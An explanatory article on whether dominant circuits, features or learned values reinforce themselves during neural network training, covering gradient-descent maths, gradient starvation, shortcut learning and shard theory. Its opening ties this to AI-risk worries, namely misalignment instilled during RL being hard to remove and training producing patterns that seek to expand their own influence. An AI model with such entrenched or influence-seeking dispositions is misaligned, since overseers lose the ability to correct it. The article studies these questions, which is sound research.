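# Do circuits and learned values that already steer a neural network get reinforced most during training?

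## What is claimed about circuits and values reinforcing themselves?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually starts from small random weights and changes them a little at a time until the network does its task well. Some parts of the network grow quickly while others hardly change, and some researchers have proposed that the parts that already shape the output most grow further for that reason alone. They have made this claim about single computations in tiny networks and about dispositions they call values. The idea is usually called "rich get richer", but it covers several different claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

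People concerned with AI risk ask this question because a bad disposition that forms early in training might be hard to remove. Geodesic Research, an organisation that studies how early training shapes what follows, warns that misalignment instilled while a model trains on rewards may be difficult to remove afterwards. In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) also worries that training could produce patterns that seek to expand their own influence.

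### How training changes a network

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or text, into an output through layers of arithmetic in which the weights act as multipliers. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is, often half the squared difference between the output and the right answer. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which lists how quickly the loss would rise or fall as each weight changes, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

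Backpropagation computes the slopes. It works backwards from the error at the output, layer by layer, dividing the correction among the weights according to how much each one affected the result. A simple example is a network that multiplies its input *x* by a weight *a* and then by a weight *b*. If the input and the right answer are both 1 and both weights are 0.2, the output is 0.04, which leaves a residual (the error still to correct) of 0.96. The correction to *b* is proportional to the residual times *a*, or 0.192. If both weights were 0.1, it would be 0.099. The correction to *b* is about twice as large in the first case because *a* is twice as large. Much of the theory of self-reinforcement is based on this multiplication.

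In large networks, researchers usually study these effects in circuits rather than in individual weights. A circuit is a set of weights, together with the intermediate values they produce, that carries out one identifiable computation. A feature is a property of the input that the network can detect and use to choose its output. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) uses pictures of coloured digits, where one feature is the colour (red or green) and another is whether the digit is below five. Its theory gives each feature its own subnetwork, which the training examples reinforce to the extent that their gradients line up with the overall update. The theory assumes that these subnetworks exist and do not overlap. Real networks may not divide this neatly, so a circuit's strength is easier to define in theory than to measure.

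### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

In supervised training, every input comes with the right answer, but in reinforcement learning (RL) the model receives only a score, called the reward, for the output it produces. The model's policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses outputs in each situation. Training raises the probability of outputs that earn more reward than the policy's current average and lowers the probability of those that earn less. The difference between an output's reward and that average is called its advantage.

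Language models normally go through both kinds of training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard order as pretraining on text, then supervised fine-tuning, then RL. The first two stages fit the model to a fixed body of data, whereas in RL the model learns from its own outputs, as the blog version of the paper stresses. This creates a second route to self-reinforcement, besides the multiplication of weights. RL can't reward a good answer that the model never tries, but it can repeatedly reward a habit that the model already has.

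### What calling something a "value" commits one to

In this literature, "value" usually means much less than a want or a feeling. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. They then placed each agent in new mazes with two objects and recorded, over 100 attempts per pair, which one it reached first. Training had not specified which object to choose. They gave each object a single score, fitted to some of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the other pairs. In this usage, an agent "values" red if red objects tend to score highly. The claim is that the agent's choices are consistent in situations it has not met before, not that the preference is located in a particular part of the network.

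*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) uses *motivation* in a similarly minimal sense, to mean a computation that favours whatever actions the AI predicts will lead to some result. The result can be as simple as a closing bracket in a line of code. The definition is explicitly meant for predicting behaviour and does not require any component resembling a belief or a desire.

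CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) attributes shard theory to Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. The theory holds that values consist of shards, which are computations that activate in certain contexts and push behaviour toward certain outcomes. According to Udell and Noosphere89, when a shard's activity leads to reward, training strengthens the circuits that implement it, so the shard activates more readily in similar contexts later.

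This is a stronger claim because it ties the value to particular circuits. It also depends on exactly what reward strengthens. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it, but a few months later he withdrew that wording because it isn't true in general. Under backpropagation, a computation that ran but made no difference to the output gets no correction through that output, and one that pushed against a rewarded action tends to lose strength.

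### Four claims under one phrase

*Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which argues for studying simplified networks first, uses "rich-get-richer" to describe how a larger layer makes the next layer grow faster. Geodesic Research's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses the same phrase for competition between equally rewarded actions. In *Shard Theory*, David Udell (2022) writes that reinforced computations acquire "staying power", which could mean that they grow faster or that they last.

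Suppose a network has to recognise red crosses. One circuit detects red and another detects crosses. In the training pictures, every red object is a cross and every cross is red, so either circuit alone could do the task. Each circuit has two equal weights, and its strength is their product. The colour circuit starts at 0.04 and the shape circuit at 0.01.

*Compounding growth* means that a component's rate of growth rises with its present strength. For a two-layer network of this kind, the equations that Nam and colleagues set out reduce to

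rate of growth = 2 × *u* × E[*x*²] × (*S* − *u*),

where *u* is the circuit's strength, *S* the strength it needs, and E[*x*²] the average squared size of its feature in the data. The last bracket is the error that remains. Let the network report colour and shape as two separate answers, so that each circuit has its own error to correct, and set both *S* and E[*x*²] to 1. The colour circuit at first grows almost four times as fast. By the time it reaches 0.5, the shape circuit has got to about 0.2. But then the colour circuit begins to run out of error while the other still has plenty, and both finish at 1. Growth compounded throughout, and the early leader's proportional lead shrank from the first step.

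*Share growth* is a stronger claim: a component's fraction of the total influence rises even though its rivals are equally useful. In the RL version of the example, the colour circuit determines the network's action on 40% of attempts and the shape circuit on 10%. These attempts all succeed and get a reward of 1, while the other half fail and get 0. The average reward is 0.5, so both circuits have an advantage of 0.5. In Geodesic Research's model, each option has an adjustable score that sets its probability, and the score changes by the option's probability times its advantage. The colour circuit's score therefore rises by 0.2 and the shape circuit's by 0.05. After one full-sized step, the colour circuit determines about 50% of attempts and the shape circuit about 11%, so colour's share of the successes rises from 80% to 82%. Geodesic Research proves that in the idealised, continuous form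 of this model, the ratio between two equally good options keeps rising as long as a worse option exists. The group also says that a toy model does not establish the same effect in language models.

In *gradient starvation*, one feature reduces the error so far that other useful features receive almost no gradient. When the two circuits in supervised training add up to a single answer, they share one error. Both grow until their strengths sum to 1 and learning stops, with colour at 0.8 and shape at 0.2. On its own, the shape circuit would have reached 1. If colour had started a hundred times stronger than shape, shape would have stalled near 0.01. The ratio between their strengths stays constant in this case, so one circuit can starve another without increasing its own share of the total.

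A component is *entrenched* if it keeps its lead after training has stopped favouring it or has begun to favour a rival. Suppose new pictures arrive in which colour and shape vary independently and only crosses count. The colour circuit now causes errors, so gradient descent shrinks it, and in this small model the shape circuit soon overtakes it. Suppose instead that the new pictures contain nothing red. Then the colour circuit gets no gradient and stays at 0.8, so it will still respond the next time something red appears. Brown and Young report similar persistence in agents that still valued features of the first goal after a second stage of training on a goal that lacked them. The mazes in those runs had no distractor objects, so nothing in the second stage penalised the old preference, and its persistence is weaker evidence of entrenchment than it would be if training had worked against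 it.

### The equal-usefulness test

Whenever a circuit grows, ordinary selection remains a simpler possible explanation than self-reinforcement. Training strengthens what works, and the circuit may work better than the others. In the coloured-digit experiments of Li and colleagues, the network learned colour quickly and came to rely mainly on the digit only later. They attribute early leads of this kind to the features themselves, because networks first learn the features that explain more of the variation in the data, so colour did not need an existing lead to pull ahead.

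Circuits reinforce themselves only if stronger circuits grow more than equally useful weaker ones. In supervised training, two circuits are equally useful if the same increase in strength would reduce the loss by the same amount. In RL, they are equally useful if the actions they produce have the same advantage. The growth equation above shows that a test must match the size of the feature and the remaining error, so that the circuits differ only in strength.

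A one-layer network fails the test because the correction to a weight depends on the feature and the error but not on any other weight. Two such weights that start at 0.04 and 0.01 and share one error each gain exactly 0.475, so the larger starting value doesn't increase the gain. In the two-layer network, the gains are 0.76 and 0.19. This result passes the test for compounding growth but fails it for share growth, which is one reason to specify which claim is being tested before looking at the result.

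Correlation with reward is the easiest confounder to miss. A trait is any measurable property of a model's outputs or activations whose frequency one can follow through training. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the average level *T* of a trait changes in one update by

Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω* Δ*s*].

Here *s* is how strongly an input-output pair shows the trait, and *ω* is the pair's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The first term is selection, the covariance between showing the trait and becoming more likely. The second term covers changes in the trait score itself, and is zero if every output keeps its score. Biologists call this the Price equation.

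Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended on a hidden quality of the action, not on the trait. The trait still rose when it was positively correlated with quality, and fell when the correlation was negative. Someone who knew how the reward worked but saw only the rising curve could easily have mistaken it for self-reinforcement. The covariance in the equation would be positive under either explanation, so telling them apart requires comparing outputs that earn the same reward with and without the trait.

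Circuits can also differ in more than strength at the start of training. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding et al., 2024) treats competing representations inside a network as subnetworks that begin with different signals. It relates this to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which proposes that some subnetworks present before training could match the full network's accuracy if trained alone. Such a subnetwork may become dominant because it is better placed to learn, and its early strength may only be a sign of that. The cleanest way to separate the effect of strength from these other differences is to set the starting strength by hand.

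Geodesic Research suggests a similar experiment for language models: fine-tune a model so that a chosen fraction of its attempts show a quirk that doesn't affect reward, such as calling software bugs goblins, then run RL and see how the quirk's final frequency depends on its initial one. The experiment would need many runs, because in Geodesic Research's own simulations, policies that started out equally likely to take two equally rewarded actions still drifted toward one or the other, depending on which they happened to sample first. Chance alone would leave the quirk's average frequency across runs unchanged, so self-reinforcement would show up as an average increase in a quirk that starts in more than half of the attempts.

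## Why would gradient descent add more to what is already strong?

Gradient descent adds more to a strong circuit because backpropagation multiplies the correction to each weight by the circuit's other weights. The red and cross detectors in the earlier example had two weights each, so the stronger one grew faster but the ratio of their strengths stayed the same. If they had three or more weights each, that ratio would increase in favor of the stronger one.

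### From the chain rule to a growth law

A chain of *n* weights, each equal to *a*, contributes *u* = *aⁿ* to the output when its input is 1. By the chain rule, which backpropagation uses, a small change in one weight changes the output by that amount times the product of the other weights, *aⁿ⁻¹*. If the loss is half the squared error and the steps are very small, gradient descent changes each weight at the rate *r* × *aⁿ⁻¹*, where *r* is the residual.

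The same factor then enters a second time. All *n* weights move together, and the movement of each one changes the contribution by *aⁿ⁻¹* times as much. The contribution therefore grows at the rate

*n* × *aⁿ⁻¹* × *r* × *aⁿ⁻¹* = *n* × *r* × *u*^(2 − 2/*n*).

The exponent is 0 for a single weight, 1 for two weights and 4/3 for three, and it approaches 2 for very long chains. It is positive for two or more weights, so growth compounds. Whether the stronger chain's share also rises depends on percentage growth, which is the rate divided by *u*, or *n* × *r* × *u*^(1 − 2/*n*). With two weights, the exponent in this formula is 0, so strong and weak chains grow by the same percentage. The stronger chain grows by a larger percentage only with three or more weights.

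Suppose two such chains, with weights *a* and *b*, feed one output whose target is 1. Their contributions *u* and *v* start at 0.008 and 0.001, and both chains are trained on the same residual, 1 − *u* − *v*.

| Weights per chain | Growth rate of *u* | What stays constant | Final contributions | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *r* | *u* − *v* = 0.007 | 0.50 and 0.50 | about 1:1 |
| 2 | 2*ru* | *u*/*v* = 8 | 0.89 and 0.11 | 8:1 |
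| 3 | 3*ru*^(4/3) | 1/*b* − 1/*a* = 5 | 0.995 and 0.005 | about 215:1 |

The results are easy to check. With one weight per chain, both chains get identical corrections, so the gap between their contributions stays at 0.007 until they sum to 1, at 0.5035 and 0.4965. With two weights, the ratio of the contributions stays at 8 to 1, so they end at 8/9 and 1/9. With three, the starting weights are 0.2 and 0.1, because their cubes are 0.008 and 0.001. Each weight grows at *r* times its own square, so its reciprocal falls at the rate *r* whatever its size. The reciprocals start at 5 and 10 and stay 5 apart. Training ends when the cubes sum to 1, with weights of about 0.998 and 0.167.

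The weaker chain in the last row grew more than fourfold, from 0.001 to 0.0046, but its share of the total fell from 11% to 0.5%. In the middle row, the leading chain climbed from 0.008 to 0.89 with an early burst of accelerating growth, but its share didn't change, because the other chain stayed at exactly one eighth of its size throughout. A training curve for the leading chain therefore can't show whether its share is growing unless it is compared with the curve for the other chain.

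### Exact dynamics of deep linear networks

The chains are the simplest case of a deep linear network, which only multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn. It can compute no more than a single matrix could, but it learns differently. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved its training equations in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. They divided the data into modes, each of which pairs an input pattern with its corresponding output pattern. A mode's correlation strength *s* measures how closely the two are linked in the data.

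With two weight matrices, two numbers *a* and *b* describe the network's progress on a mode. If the learning rate sets the unit of time, they obey

growth of *a* = *b* × (*s* − *ab*), growth of *b* = *a* × (*s* − *ab*).

The difference *a*² − *b*² never changes, so layers that start equal in magnitude stay equal. In that case, the product *u* = *ab* grows at the rate 2*u*(*s* − *u*), as in the earlier two-layer equation. This produces an S-shaped curve with a long plateau, a rapid rise and a levelling off at *s*. For *n* matrices the rate is *n* × *u*^(2 − 2/*n*) × (*s* − *u*), which is the growth law of the chains with *s* − *u* as the residual.

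These equations allow a comparison between a head start and a more useful feature. In the two-matrix case, a mode that starts at *u*₀ is half learned after a time of

(1/2*s*) × ln(*s*/*u*₀ − 1).

With correlation strength *s* = 1, a mode that starts at 0.008 is half learned after 2.4 units of time, and one that starts at 0.001 after 3.5. If the mode that starts at 0.001 has *s* = 2 instead, it takes only 1.9 units and is half learned first. The time depends on the logarithm of the starting size, so an eightfold head start shortens it less than doubling *s* does. Integrating the three-matrix equation for the same two modes gives 4.1 units for the one with the head start and 4.7 for the one with the stronger correlation, so the head start matters more in the deeper network.

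The exact solution assumes squared error, infinitely small steps and whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It also assumes that the starting weights already line up with the modes and are equally large in every layer. When Saxe and colleagues simulated linear networks from small random weights instead, the curves stayed close to the theory. A network with a tanh nonlinearity, which flattens out for large inputs, learned the same task in a similar way, although Saxe and colleagues expected this agreement to depend on the problem.

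Under these assumptions the modes don't compete, because each has its own target *s* and its own residual. Each eventually reaches its target. Two circuits compete only if both can serve the same mode.

### Several pathways with one target

Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022) studied that case in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*. Their networks contain separate stacks of layers, called pathways, whose outputs add up to one answer. For deep pathways and strong modes, they derived the conserved quantity that determines the result of the three-weight example, and found that competition becomes more severe with depth.

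They tested this on a small set of 8 items with 15 properties, using two pathways with 1,000 units per hidden layer. With two weight matrices per pathway, both pathways learned roughly half of every mode, because wide random pathways start almost equal. With three or four matrices, the split was uneven, and with seven, each of the strongest modes was almost entirely in one pathway or the other. A different random start could change which pathway learned which mode. Networks with common nonlinearities showed the same trend. The theory assumes linear layers, whitened inputs, small steps and very wide layers. In the limit of infinite width, the initial differences vanish and the pathways share every mode equally.

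A pathway that dominates after a random start may also have had some other advantage. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) instead created the lead themselves. They integrated the equations for two pathways over 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) and froze one pathway for the first 15. The other pathway ended with more of the feature, and the effect grew as they increased the depth from 2 to 13 layers. The same freeze at epoch 100 made almost no difference.

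The experimenters then trained a full network with two four-layer pathways. When they froze one pathway for the first 150 epochs, the other ended up with every feature. Freezing a pathway in the middle of training affected only the features that the network had not yet learned. When they also permanently removed one feature from the free pathway, the frozen pathway learned exactly that feature after it was unfrozen, so it could still learn. This is close to an ideal test of whether a head start matters between equally useful pathways, because both had the same inputs, target and architecture, and the experimenters chose which one got ahead.

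The "neural race" is a related idea with a different cause. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, analysed gated deep linear networks, in which switches turn parts of the network on or off for each example. The switches let the network compute nonlinear functions while each active pathway stays linear. Their main example has *M* input domains and *M* output domains, which makes *M*² possible tasks. A network could use a separate pathway for every task or send many tasks through a shared hidden layer.

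If *P* tasks pass through a hidden layer, its weights grow at a rate proportional to *P*, and the input and output weights grow at a rate proportional to the square root of *P*. With 10 input and 10 output domains, a fully shared layer serves 100 tasks. If two pathways have equal weights and equal residual error, but one serves all 100 tasks and the other serves only one, the shared pathway's hidden weights grow 100 times as fast and its input and output weights grow 10 times as fast. In a network with both kinds of pathway, the shared one therefore learns first and comes to dominate. In simulations, this happened reliably once training covered about 40% of the possible input-output pairs, and the network then also handled pairs it had never seen. Tests with transformed versions of two standard image datasets gave a similar threshold.

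The shared pathway has an advantage partly because it is more useful than competing pathways, in the sense of the equal-usefulness test. The same increase in its weights lowers the loss on more examples. Because growth is multiplicative, this difference in usefulness leads to near-total dominance. The derivation also requires that the researchers specify the switches in advance, that the tasks have compatible correlation patterns, and that the weights start small and aligned with those patterns.

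### Growth and competition in nonlinear models

Many analyses of nonlinear networks arrive at a similar law,

*x*′ = *a* × *x*^*P*,

where *x* measures how well a neuron already matches a useful direction in the input, *x*′ is its rate of growth, and *a* is now a positive constant. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, describe this as independent amplification. The chains follow it early in training, while the residual has hardly moved, with *P* = 2 − 2/*n*. If *P* is 1, growth is exponential and the ratio between two equally useful features stays constant. If *P* is greater than 1, the ratio widens, and the time a feature needs to take off is proportional to 1/*x*^(*P* − 1). With *P* = 2, for example, a feature that starts half as strong waits twice as long.

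The law holds only if the weights start so small that the network's output stays near zero for a while. Each neuron then grows almost independently of the others. The loss often alternates between long plateaus and sudden drops as the network learns one feature after another. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), proofs of this pattern covered linear networks and two-layer nonlinear networks on particular data, but the full course of training in deeper networks was still an open problem.

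Zhou and colleagues removed the assumption of tiny weights. They studied two-layer networks learning a multi-index model, a function that depends on its input only through a few hidden directions. With weights of ordinary starting size, the network's output matters from the beginning, and the neurons affect one another through the shared error. The network first fits the average of the target, which nearly fixes the total squared size of its weights. After that, some groups of weights can grow only if others shrink. Let *p* be the favoured group and *q* its competitor. Up to small errors,

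growth of *p* = *p* × [*G* + *κ*(1 − *p*)], growth of *q* = *q* × *G*,

where *G* = *A*(1 − *p* − *Bq*) − *λ*. The shared term *G* falls as either group grows, and *λ* is the strength of weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. These are Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for species that compete for the same food.

This competition happens twice. Weight moves first from irrelevant directions into the space spanned by the hidden directions, and then from neurons spread across that space to neurons aligned with a single hidden direction. In both cases *p* gains on *q* because of the extra term *κ*(1 − *p*), not because *p* is larger. If *κ* were zero, the ratio between them would never change, as with the two-weight chains. A head start matters between the two transfers, when it determines which neurons become aligned. A neuron's squared alignment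 with a hidden direction grows at a rate roughly proportional to its own square, so the neurons that start closest to that direction reach it first. Weight decay speeds up the second transfer, making the competitor shrink exponentially relative to the favoured group instead of only about as fast as 1/time.

The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, hidden directions at right angles to one another, and an activation function that treats positive and negative inputs alike. It also slightly modifies the training rule for a short period. Ordinary gradient descent went through the same stages in a simulation with 250 neurons and 20 hidden directions.

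A second 2026 result explicitly distinguishes a head start from usefulness. Independent component analysis separates mixed signals into independent sources, such as individual voices from microphones that each pick up several. In *Learnability and Competition in High-Dimensional Multi-Component ICA*, Genç, Demir and Doğan (2026) analysed a version that learns several sources at once and keeps its estimates of them at right angles to each other after every step. The estimates evolve almost independently if each starts out resembling a different source, but two that start out resembling the same source compete for it.

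For two sources and a cubic learning rule, the first estimate is on the boundary between them when

*Q*₂ = ± √[(*m*₁ − 3)/(*m*₂ − 3)] × *Q*₁.

Here *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are the estimate's overlaps with the two sources, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the sources' fourth moments. A normal distribution has a fourth moment of 3, and the method can detect a source only by its departure from normality. If the second source's fourth moment is four times as far from 3 as the first's, the estimate will learn the second source even if its initial overlap with that source is only slightly more than half its overlap with the first. A large enough initial overlap with the first source will still make the estimate learn that one instead.

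The estimate that loses the competition can still learn another source, because the competition comes from the right-angle constraint rather than a shared residual. In one run, both estimates first moved toward the same source. When one had nearly captured it, the constraint forced the other to turn back and learn the remaining source. The theory is exact only in the limit of very high-dimensional data with a fixed number of sources, and it assumes that the algorithm sees one sample at a time.

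### When the effect disappears

Chains with separate targets don't compete, just as colour and shape didn't compete when the network output them separately. With three weights per chain, the stronger chain would pull further ahead at first, but both would still reach their targets. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) uses gated networks to model networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones. In these models, one pathway affects another's error only if both end at the same output and their inputs are correlated.

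Large starting weights weaken the effect even when the target is shared. If all the starting weights in the three-weight example are four times larger, at 0.8 and 0.4, the contributions start at 0.512 and 0.064. The ratio between them is still 8:1, but they end at about 0.92 and 0.08, or 11:1, compared with 215:1 from the smaller weights. The larger contribution starts closer to its final value, so its advantage has less time to compound.

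Very wide networks with large starting weights can enter the lazy regime, where a tiny change in each weight is enough to fit the training data and the network's features barely change. The factors *aⁿ⁻¹* in the growth law then stay close to their starting values. A strong circuit still gets larger corrections than a weak one, but those corrections no longer increase as it grows, so its growth does not compound. When the features change substantially, the network is in the rich regime.

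The neural race also disappears in the lazy regime. When Saxe and colleagues gave their gated networks larger initial weights, the networks still learned every trained task. But they kept a different random representation for each input domain instead of forming a shared one, and they failed on input-output pairs left out of training.

The boundary between the lazy and rich regimes is less sharp than their names suggest. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) examined small networks on algorithmic tasks such as modular addition. In an early phase that previous work had attributed to lazy learning, the networks' internal representations were already improving, but more slowly than the final layer. *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* identifies random starting weights from which a network learns exponentially fast, without the usual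 plateau, and still ends with rich representations, so a fast start doesn't reliably indicate lazy learning either. To tell whether a circuit's growth could have compounded, one has to measure how far its weights or features moved.

The growth law assumes steps so small that training is nearly continuous. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) showed that larger steps can reverse the strongest pathway's gains and rebalance the pathways. The argument depends on sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss around a solution. Gradient descent cannot settle where sharpness exceeds 2 divided by the step size. For pathways of *n* layers that share a mode, sharpness is *n* times the sum of the pathways' contributions, each raised to the power 2 − 2/*n*.

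In the three-weight example, a solution with everything in one chain has a sharpness of 3, and an even split has about 2.4. A step size above 2/3 therefore makes the lopsided solution unstable, while the even split remains stable up to about 0.84. At step sizes between these limits, one pathway first takes over, as it would with small steps. As the output nears the target, it begins to swing above and below it, and these oscillations move strength back to the weaker pathway until the solution is flat enough to be stable. With two weights per chain, every split is equally sharp, so the oscillations don't rebalance the pathways. Rebalancing, like share growth, therefore requires more than two weights per chain. Even larger steps can disrupt the process by flipping the sign of the leading pathway. The theory covers linear pathways with balanced layers, but Kim and Lee also saw rebalancing in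 a small tanh network.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects whether a network learns stronger patterns first. Muon, which DeepSeek used to train its language model DeepSeek-V4, rescales the update to each weight matrix so that all directions in it change at about the same speed. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that in two-layer linear networks that start small, gradient descent learns the modes one after another, strongest first, whereas a simplified Muon without momentum learns them all at the same speed until each is complete. The paper also proves that in a linear form of attention, the operation language models use to combine information from different words, gradient descent learns the parallel units, called heads, one by one, while simplified Muon learns them together.

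If the weights in the three-weight example all moved at equal speed, the contributions would end near 0.59 and 0.41, and the 8:1 lead would almost vanish. The choice of optimiser also changed what a nonlinear image network relied on. Dragutinović and colleagues added a bright pixel to each handwritten digit, at a position that also identified the digit. They trained networks on the same data with different optimisers, then tested them on images where digit and pixel disagreed. The network trained with gradient descent classified by the digit more often, while the one trained with Muon classified by the pixel more often. A growth law derived for plain gradient descent may therefore not hold for a large model trained with a different optimiser.

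## Does a feature learned early stop others from being learned?

A feature that a network learns early can slow the learning of others almost to a halt, because the network learns them all from the same remaining error. How long the delay lasts depends mainly on whether the early feature is ever wrong. If it is right on every training example, the network may not learn other useful features in any realistic amount of training. But if it is wrong on some examples, those examples keep supplying gradient, and the network can often learn a better feature from them.

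### How the gradient runs out

The earlier examples used squared error, so learning stopped when the output was exactly right. Networks that sort inputs into two classes usually train on the logistic loss, log(1 + *e*^(−*m*)). Here *m* is the margin, which is positive when the network picks the right class and larger when it is more confident in that class. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but never reaches zero.

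Suppose that a training example has two useful features, each of size 1, and that the margin is the sum of their weights. Gradient descent then increases both weights at the rate

1/(1 + *e*^*m*).

The two features share the residual of the logistic loss, which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.0067 at a margin of 5. If the network has already reached a margin of 5 with one feature when it starts to use the other, it learns the second feature about 75 times more slowly than it would have at the start of training.

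Integrating the equation shows how much the early feature slows the late one, even though the two are equally useful and differ only in when they start. The early weight, growing alone, takes about 152 units of time to get from 0 to 5. In the next 152 units, the late weight gets from 0 to only about 0.56, although it would have reached 5 if it had been alone.

Growth doesn't compound in this single-layer model. Starvation needs only a shared residual and something that puts one feature ahead, such as a head start or a larger size, though compounding growth in deeper networks can increase the lead. If both weights start at 0 but the second feature has a size of 0.1, its weight grows a tenth as fast, and each unit of weight adds a tenth as much to the margin. The second feature therefore contributes only 1% as much as the first.

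### The formal theory

Combes and colleagues coined the term "gradient starvation" in 2018, and Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed a formal theory of it in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). In their simplest demonstration, they trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. When the experimenters shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and the Adam optimiser did not change this.

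The theory assumes two classes, two interacting features and a very wide network in the lazy regime. A "feature" in this theory is more abstract than colour or shape. Pezeshki and colleagues take a matrix that records how much each weight affects the output on each training example, and split it into independent directions. Each direction is a feature, and its strength *s* measures how much of the matrix it accounts for. If *z*\* is the trained network's response to a feature, then feature *i* starves feature *j* when

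d*z*ⱼ\*/d(*s*ᵢ²) < 0.

Feature *i* starves feature *j* if making *i* stronger would leave the trained network responding less to *j*. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one if some examples contain a little of both. An example that mainly contains the weaker feature then also contains some of the stronger one, which reduces the residual on that example and leaves less signal for learning the weaker feature.

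This definition compares the end points of training on different data, but doesn't track the gradient during a single run. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that Pezeshki and colleagues never explicitly show gradients shrinking over time. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) measured gradients directly in networks that combine images with other data. When the whole network shared one loss, the gradient reaching the image part rose briefly and then collapsed as the dominant type of data reduced the joint error. The image part kept learning when an auxiliary loss partly isolated the gradients.

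Transformers, the networks behind most language models, alternate between attention and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process what attention has combined. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) proves that the gradient reaching attention is at most a certain multiple of the square root of the loss. If the MLP memorises the training data and the loss falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, this limit falls to a tenth, provided that the MLP doesn't also become more sensitive to its input.

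Some uses of the term describe a weaker effect. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) argues that syntactic features starve semantic ones in transformers, because the loss is much steeper in the directions that encode syntax. It approximates the loss as a bowl that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. In such a bowl, progress in a steep direction doesn't change the gradient in a shallow one, so the network would learn semantics just as slowly if there were no syntax to learn.

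### Spectral decoupling

Pezeshki and colleagues proposed a remedy called spectral decoupling. It replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's outputs, adding (*c*/2)*m*² to the loss for each example, where *c* sets the strength of the penalty. In their theory this cancels the terms that link the features, and the best margin for every example satisfies

1/(1 + *e*^*m*) = *cm*.

With *c* = 0.1, for instance, the best margin is about 1.63 for every example. A feature that produces a huge margin on some examples and a tiny one on others is no longer a good solution by itself, so it leaves error for other features to correct.

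They tested the method on coloured digits like those of Li and colleagues. The label was whether the digit was below five. The colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training pictures, depending on the set, but in only 10% of the test pictures. They also made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a classifier that judged every digit correctly would score 75%. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling. A network trained on grey pictures, which could not use colour, reached 73.0%.

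The penalised network had still learned colour. When shown coloured pictures without a digit, both networks answered by colour and were right only 9.4% of the time. But the ordinary network answered with almost complete confidence and the penalised one did not, so in the penalised network a digit's shape could outweigh its colour. The test accuracy is optimistic, because Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the settings on the test conditions, as they did for the competing methods.

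In the other main test, a network had to classify photographs of celebrities by whether their hair was blond or dark. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training photographs. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the worst-classified group from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. This test used a variant of the penalty with four settings, tuned separately for the two classes. Both experiments fit the theory, but neither measured the gradients, and a penalty on confidence might help for other reasons.

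### Which feature gets ahead

Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient descent to find simple solutions. It concerns which feature a network learns first, whereas gradient starvation concerns how that feature then affects the learning of others. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known early demonstration of simplicity bias. It measures a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as accurately as that feature allows. A simple feature might be positive for one class and negative for the other, while a complex one might alternate between the classes several times as its value increases.

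The experimenters tested which features a trained network used by shuffling the values of one or more features among the examples and leaving the rest unchanged. Shuffling the simplest feature reduced accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex features had no effect, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple feature. When the experimenters removed the simple feature before training, the networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy. The networks could therefore learn the complex features from the same number of examples, but the presence of the simple one had kept them from using those features.

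The same thing happened with images that had a handwritten zero or one above a photograph of a car or truck. Several standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy. In another test on artificial data, the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while every complex feature always did. The networks still relied on the simple feature and got about 5% of new examples wrong.

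Later work found that simplicity is only part of the explanation. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity* (how reliably it indicates the right answer) from its *availability* (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They say that Pezeshki and colleagues' notion of strength mixes the two. They define a shortcut as a feature that is more available but less predictive than the core feature.

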